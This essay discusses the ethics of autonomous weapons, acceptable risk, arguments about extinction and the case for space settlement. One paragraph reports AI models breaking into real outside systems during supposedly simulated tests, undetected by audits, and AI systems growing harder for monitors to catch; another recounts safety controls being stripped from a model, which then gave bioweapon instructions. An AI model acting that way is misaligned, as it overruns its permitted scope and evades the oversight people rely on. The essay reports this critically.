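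Lin and colleagues first suggest comparing the robot to a child whose parents raise it for the army. People accept such recruits, so a robot trained for the same purpose might be acceptable too. But they acknowledge that the child grows up able to choose another life, so their main answer is the slave morality described earlier, which makes the robot a tool and leaves the commander responsible. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) similarly argues that such machines can malfunction but can't commit war crimes, because they inherit their goals from people.

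This answer rules out much of the original example, because a robot with no ends of its own would not want revenge. It also narrows the disagreement, since Sparrow accepts that a commander can be responsible for weapons that merely go astray, and Lin and colleagues agree that nobody should build a robot that sets its own goals. They still disagree about robots that have fixed goals but learn for themselves whom to attack.

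For those robots, the report's answer fits badly with its case for using them, because the better a robot is, the harder it is to find someone to blame for its rare crimes. Suppose years of testing show that a robot is much safer for civilians than human soldiers are. A commander sends it on a suitable mission, and it kills a surrendering soldier because of a fault that no test had revealed. Under the report's exception for faulty machines, the blame would pass to the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer was also careful, it is hard to see what anyone did wrong.

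Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, handle this better because they separate negligence from bad luck. Sparrow had compared robots to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller agree about the children but argue that someone else is still responsible. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they committed, as are his lieutenants. Likewise, someone who hands a learner the keys to a car and walks off is responsible for the crash, and an army that sends out a robot without the necessary competence is responsible for the harm it does.

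For a competent robot, they borrow the engineering idea of a "tolerance level". Nobody builds a bridge to survive everything. A truck driver who ignores the posted weight limit is responsible if the bridge collapses, and so is a builder whose concrete fails because it contains too much sand. But if the bridge met a proper standard and fell in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame. Society accepted a small risk because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

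Simpson and Müller think that killer robots can also cause deaths for which nobody is blameworthy, and that this need not make the robots impermissible. In their view, permissibility depends on whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, so governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and build such robots. Unlike Arkin, they want to defend the robots without relying on the total number of lives saved.

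I find the bridge comparison persuasive about blame, but less clear about what counts as fair in war. People who cross a bridge benefit from it, while villagers facing an armed robot may get only danger from it. If the war will happen anyway and the robot is safer for the villagers than soldiers would be, they do benefit. If the robot protects soldiers by shifting risk onto the villagers, the villagers have a strong complaint. And if the war started only because the robot made it less of a burden to fight, comparing the robot with human soldiers leaves out most of the harm.

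### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow later developed a different argument, which doesn't depend on finding someone to punish. In *Robots and respect*, he considers whether killing people by robot fails to respect their humanity. He concedes that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool its commander uses to kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, much as it does with the treatment of a corpse. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

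The slave morality therefore also helps answer this argument, because it makes the robot a means. But it can't settle what the convention should be. People might come to see a robot's attack as no more insulting than a missile's, or decide that a human should always make the choice to kill someone. Sparrow's argument is strongest if the second view is widespread and people have good reasons to keep it.

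### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main international talks take place under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons. States were already consulting there about a ban when the philosophers Simpson and Müller wrote, and the two cited the 1997 Ottawa Treaty on landmines as evidence that countries can agree to give up a weapon. The US Defense Department issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The overview *Warfare* (September 2026) defines these weapons as ones that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. It still treats the proper restrictions as an open question and lists gaps in accountability among the main concerns.

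### Changing the soldier instead

An army that wants fighters who don't tire or panic could also try to alter its human soldiers. Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Abney addressed this possibility in their 2013 report "Enhanced Warfighters: Risk, Ethics, and Policy". A drug might partly give a person some of the advantages that the navy report claims for robots, such as resistance to fatigue and fear.

Altering soldiers avoids much of Sparrow's problem. A soldier on a drug that prevents sleep can usually still understand an order, refuse it and stand trial. If the drug impaired the soldier's judgment, whoever ordered its use would presumably share the blame. If it left the soldier unable to tell civilians from fighters, sending that soldier into a town would violate the principle of discrimination, whether or not the law counted the soldier as a weapon.

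But an altered soldier can still die, so the army loses the clearest benefit of using robots. The soldier also bears the side effects, possibly long after the war. Lin and colleagues asked in their earlier navy report whether consent to a risk means much when soldiers generally can't refuse a work order. That question is more troubling when soldiers are ordered to alter their own bodies. A robot has no body to protect in this sense, and nobody needs its consent to replace its software.

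## Which risks are acceptable, and is extinction different?

Consent is also the first test in the navy report's chapter on risk, where Lin and colleagues ask what conditions a new technology must meet before anyone may use it on or near other people. Abney still used most of these tests in his lecture of 18 April 2025, some almost word for word, but he also asked whether they still work when the possible harm is human extinction.

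### The tests in the navy report

People object more to secondhand smoke than to smoking, even though the smoker runs the greater risk, because only the smoker chose it. The risk from armed robots is harder to accept for the same reason, since villagers near a battlefield never agreed to it. Lin and colleagues also ask whether consent has to be informed, and conclude that in war the question doesn't matter. The laws of war give neither enemy soldiers nor civilians a right to know what weapons they face, and a detailed warning to the enemy's civilians could itself look like terrorism.

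This shows what armies legally owe civilians, but not that civilians' lack of consent is morally unimportant. The test of who is affected makes that lack of consent relevant again. Civilians shouldn't have to bear the risks that soldiers do, especially when they have no choice.

Two further tests, which people often confuse, are how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. A ten-kilometer asteroid could wipe out humanity, but the chance of one arriving soon is tiny. In war, the principle of proportionality limits how serious the harm may be. The report accepts lethal robots in principle but would condemn an automated torture device.

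Someone also has to decide when a risk is too great. Lin and colleagues consider leaving it to each individual, but people differ widely in how much risk they fear, and bystanders would bear risks that others chose. The decision could instead follow what a fair, informed member of the relevant community would think. Lin and colleagues prefer an objective standard, which requires evidence or expert testimony. That requirement leads to what they call the first-generation problem, which is that it is hard to prove a risk is unacceptable unless some first group has already suffered from it. A kill switch doesn't solve this, because the operator uses it only after something has gone wrong.

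They propose that engineers first test the robots in places without people, then make the trials harder and more realistic, and allow contact with civilians only at the end. An army could deploy the robots once their mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. Later in the report they are less confident, because battlefields differ from test sites, a robot's program may run to millions of lines, and users routinely find errors in software that its makers have already tested. They suggest using combat robots first in areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled. This would expose fewer people to the first robots' mistakes, but any civilians who had stayed behind would still be at risk.

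### What the 2025 lecture adds

Testing is harder with AI. The lecture quotes a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said the Defense Department tests its machines until they break but can't do this with deep learning software. Abney also distinguishes two kinds of risk that people bear without consenting. A patient whose hospital secretly lets an AI read her scans bears a non-voluntary risk, while one who objects and is overruled bears an involuntary one. He considers whether voters could consent on everyone's behalf, but thinks it unrealistic that most people could give informed consent to the use of AI.

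Abney also distinguishes two kinds of error in the lecture. A false positive is finding something that isn't there, as when an autonomous weapon decides that a child holding a tree branch is a legitimate target and fires. A false negative is missing something that is there, such as a cancer on a scan. Abney asks which is worse, and the answer depends on the job. This is a problem for the navy report's standard, because a robot could make fewer mistakes than a soldier on average and still shoot more children, if most of the soldier's mistakes were letting armed men go.

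Abney also distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, like the risk of an asteroid strike while people live on Earth. A step risk comes from making a transition and disappears afterwards. Abney's example is crossing a minefield, which is equally dangerous whether it takes one minute or ten.

He applies this to proposals to slow or stop research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, assuming it would improve very quickly once it existed. Building it would be a step risk, but success could reduce other risks to humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that those other risks are 0.1% a year and that building the AI now carries a 5% risk of extinction. Waiting twenty years would mean facing about a 2% risk from those other sources. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the step to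 2%, but not if it lowers it only to 4%. The minefield comparison is misleading here because what people do with the time matters, just as spending ten minutes in a minefield with a metal detector is safer than spending one minute there without one.

### The first failure

All this applies to what Abney calls catastrophic risks, which are terrible but leave survivors who can recover. He includes climate change, at least in the short and medium term, and the use of AI in hiring, credit, health care and policing. He also cites testimony to Congress in 2023 that a team spent only $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Meta's LLaMA 2 model, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. According to SM2 Media, he told the audience that such misuses could be terrible but "none of them would make humans extinct".

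Abney thinks that extensive testing could make many such risks acceptable, with regulation and outside audits to enforce it. He acknowledges "audit-washing", in which a company exploits loopholes to pass an audit that checks nothing important, but people can learn from a failure and change the rules. An existential risk, by the definition he uses, would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He suggests that even the most rigorous testing may not make such a risk from AI acceptable, because if the first failure is extinction, nobody will be left to learn from it.

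This is a different problem from the one in the navy report, although it has the same name. In 2008 the difficulty was getting evidence, while in 2025 it is mainly the lack of a second chance. But evidence can be available even when there is no second chance. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by tracking its orbit, though nobody could recover from the impact if they were wrong. Smaller failures of AI may likewise provide evidence about larger ones. Abney's argument is therefore a good reason to demand much stronger evidence in advance, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be enough.

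It is now less clear how much evidence testing provides. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during supposedly simulated cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release audits, it said, had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's pre-release tests indicate that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let monitors, often other AI systems, catch them misbehaving. If tests can miss serious misbehavior and even cause damage, and monitors are less likely to catch what the tests miss, Abney may be relying too much on testing, even for catastrophic risks.

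### Two arguments for a duty to prevent extinction

Abney asks whether reducing existential risk is humanity's highest moral priority, and gives two arguments that it is. One is consequentialist and uses expected value:

expected value = (probability of benefit × size of benefit) − (probability of harm × size of harm)

Abney reasons that if extinction would destroy something of nearly infinite value, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite good. A consequentialist should therefore put preventing extinction ahead of reducing hunger, poverty or cancer.

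The problem with this reasoning is that it applies to any probability, however small. In an essay for Nautilus, Émile Torres cites a calculation by the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković that 10⁴⁶ people per century could come into existence if humans settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Suppose a project has one chance in 10³⁰ of securing a single century of that future. Its expected value is 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the present population, so it would rank above a guaranteed cure for every cancer. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 10³⁰ from one in 10⁴⁰, and with the smaller chance the expected value falls to a million lives.

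A "nearly infinite" value is still finite, so a low enough probability will make its expected value small. Making the value infinite doesn't help, because a project that halved the risk of extinction would then have the same infinite expected value as one that reduced it by a trillionth.

The calculation also assumes that the future will be good. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay that defends this kind of reasoning, counts adding lives with negative welfare as a moral loss, so a large and miserable future would reverse the result. These assumptions matter little if the risk is substantial. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today means about 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to act without counting future generations.

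Abney's other argument is deontological. His "Extinction Principle" holds that people must never allow the extinction of "all creatures capable of moral obligation". He infers an absolute duty to ensure that beings who can obey absolute duties continue to exist, and says that this duty overrides any other that conflicts with it. On this view, if settling other planets minimizes the risk of extinction, settling them is the highest duty.

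Duties may not work this way. A duty to keep promises doesn't require anyone to ensure that there will always be people who can make promises. Abney also moves from a duty never to allow extinction to a duty to minimize its probability, which is much more demanding. If that duty overrides every other, a government could break any promise, or perhaps kill an innocent person, to reduce the risk by one part in a trillion. The deontological argument then has the same problem with tiny probabilities as the consequentialist one.

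Abney adds that virtue ethics "may disagree". One plausible reason is that a person who let a neighbor starve to make extinction very slightly less likely would seem callous, even if the calculation favored that choice.

The principle also has a consequence for machines, though this is an inference that Abney doesn't make in the lecture. It protects creatures capable of moral obligation and doesn't mention humans, so if some machines met the conditions for moral agency, they could satisfy it after every human had died. The principle would then give people a reason to build such machines as insurance against human extinction, whereas the navy report held that nobody could yet justify the risk of building a robot that chooses its own goals. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable probably cares about humans in particular, and not only about whether any moral agents survive.

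### Robots first, people as a backup

Abney discussed settlement earlier in "Robots and Space Ethics", his chapter in the 2017 volume. The philosopher John Danaher summarizes the chapter in *Who Should Explore Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). With one exception, Abney thinks people should leave space to robots. Robots don't need food or oxygen, radiation harms them less, and losing a probe in a crash on Mars is not as bad as losing a crew.

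One reply is that human scientists can make observations in person that robots can't. Abney answers that this depends on the current limits of robots, and that robots will improve. Others think exploration lifts the human spirit. Abney suggests that space tourism could do this without public money, or that people could use virtual reality headsets to explore through robots. Danaher likes the second idea but points out that signal delay over such distances could leave the user with little more than a passive simulator.

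The exception is existential risk. Robots could watch for asteroids and deflect them, but they might miss one, and a human colony elsewhere could then keep the species going. Abney discussed this again in "Ethics of Colonization: Arguments from Existential Risk", a four-page 2019 paper in *Futures*. According to Clemson University, it appeared in a special issue he edited with the philosopher Kelly Smith. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, lists the paper among those that defend a duty to prolong the species by arguing that denying this duty is incoherent or misanthropic.

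### The Interstellar Doomsday Argument

Abney also argues that the backup may be urgent, adapting a method that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used to predict how long the Berlin Wall would stand and how long Broadway shows would run. The method assumes that nothing is special about the moment when someone observes a thing, so that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime.

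There is then a 95% probability that the observation falls in the middle 95% of the lifetime. If 97.5% of the lifetime has passed, the time left is 2.5/97.5, or 1/39, of the time elapsed, and if only 2.5% has passed, it is 39 times the time elapsed. So there is a 95% probability that the time left is between 1/39 and 39 times the time elapsed.

Abney applies this to humanity's time as a civilization that sends robots between the stars, which he dates from 2012, when the probe Voyager 1 entered interstellar space. Thirteen years later, in 2025, the limits were 122 days and 507 years. Danaher's calculation in 2019, after seven years, gave 66 days to 273 years. (Danaher says that the older doomsday argument, about the total number of humans who will ever live, assumes a normal distribution. This is a slip, because the reasoning requires a uniform one.)

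The result depends heavily on the starting event, as a few alternatives for 2025 show:

| Starting event | Time elapsed | Time left, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 enters interstellar space | 13 years | 122 days to 507 years |
| Voyager 1 launches | 48 years | 1.2 to 1,872 years |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | about 300,000 years | about 7,700 to 11.7 million years |

Abney's choice is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the moment of observation isn't special. Gott's visit to Berlin had nothing to do with when the wall went up, but people tend to discuss an achievement while it is new. Abney's reasoning would predict an early end for almost anything new. In 2013, one year into humanity's interstellar period, his calculation would have implied that the period would almost certainly end within 39 years.

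Even if the numbers were right, the period could end without humanity ending. Governments could lose interest in probes or spend the money on something else. Abney tries to close this gap by pointing to the apparent absence of aliens. He estimates that the galaxy has about 40 billion Earthlike planets, and that the average one is two or three billion years older than Earth. Self-copying probes moving at a fortieth of the speed of light could fill the galaxy in four million years, so aliens have had plenty of time to get here. One explanation for their absence is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading. It may lie ahead of humanity, if civilizations usually die out soon after reaching our level of technology. But it could equally lie in the past, if life rarely begins or rarely becomes intelligent. And if it does lie ahead, settling space is also less likely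 to succeed, since the filter has apparently stopped every earlier civilization from spreading.

Danaher notes that the mathematician Olle Häggström, in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, called the doomsday argument fallacious and a blight on thinking about the future.

### Is settlement a remedy?

Anyone who accepts the Interstellar Doomsday Argument should doubt that settlement will come in time. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build. By Abney's method, the chance that the interstellar period lasts another hundred years is 13/113, or about 12%.

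Abney himself lists several objections to settlement. The money could do good elsewhere, robots might do the job better, and settlers could carry Earth's conflicts into space or make them worse. Torres takes the last worry furthest. According to the extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018), Torres expects scattered populations to develop their own cultures, languages and governments, and concludes that spreading into space could make human annihilation more likely. Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that this picture is largely flawed and the greater danger is delaying settlement because of it. In *Risks of space colonization* (2021), Kovic agrees with Ćirković that settlement is the best hope for long-term survival, but thinks its risks, including conflict, could easily outweigh the benefits. He wants governments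 to start working on rules for space before it is too late.

How much protection a colony gives also depends on the threat. An asteroid would hit only one planet, but a hostile AI could follow the settlers, and more easily than they made the trip if Abney is right that robots travel through space better than people do. Settlement also requires consent. Smith, Abney and colleagues (2019), in *The Great Colonization Debate*, ask whether it would be right to send people into a hellish situation even if they agreed to go. The volunteers' children could not give that agreement.

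Stoner rejects any duty to prolong the species. He imagines Bea, an astronaut stranded on a planet where her brain waves are killing the native life, including gentle, intelligent creatures that have no concept of obligation. She can't contact Earth and doesn't know whether any other humans survive. She stops eating and dies so that the creatures can live. Stoner thinks she does the right thing, and that her choice is neither incoherent nor misanthropic. If he is right, the Extinction Principle is false, because Bea may be the last being capable of moral obligation.

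He then argues that humanity is in Bea's position, since it is destroying other species on Earth, and should prefer to die out sooner. This is less convincing. When critics object that people could learn to live less destructively, he answers that they must then either change or die out, but that leaves survival permissible for anyone willing to change. Ćirković (2026) defends the opposing view in *We the Living*, arguing that it is legitimate to think about settlement from the standpoint of the species as a whole.

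In his slides, Abney raises a related choice between person-affecting ethics, which counts only harms to particular people, and person-neutral ethics, which can also count the loss of people who will never exist. Even on the person-affecting view, extinction by asteroid or AI would be terrible, because it would kill about eight billion people. Those deaths are a strong reason to prevent the disaster but a weak reason to build a colony on Mars, which would save almost none of those people.
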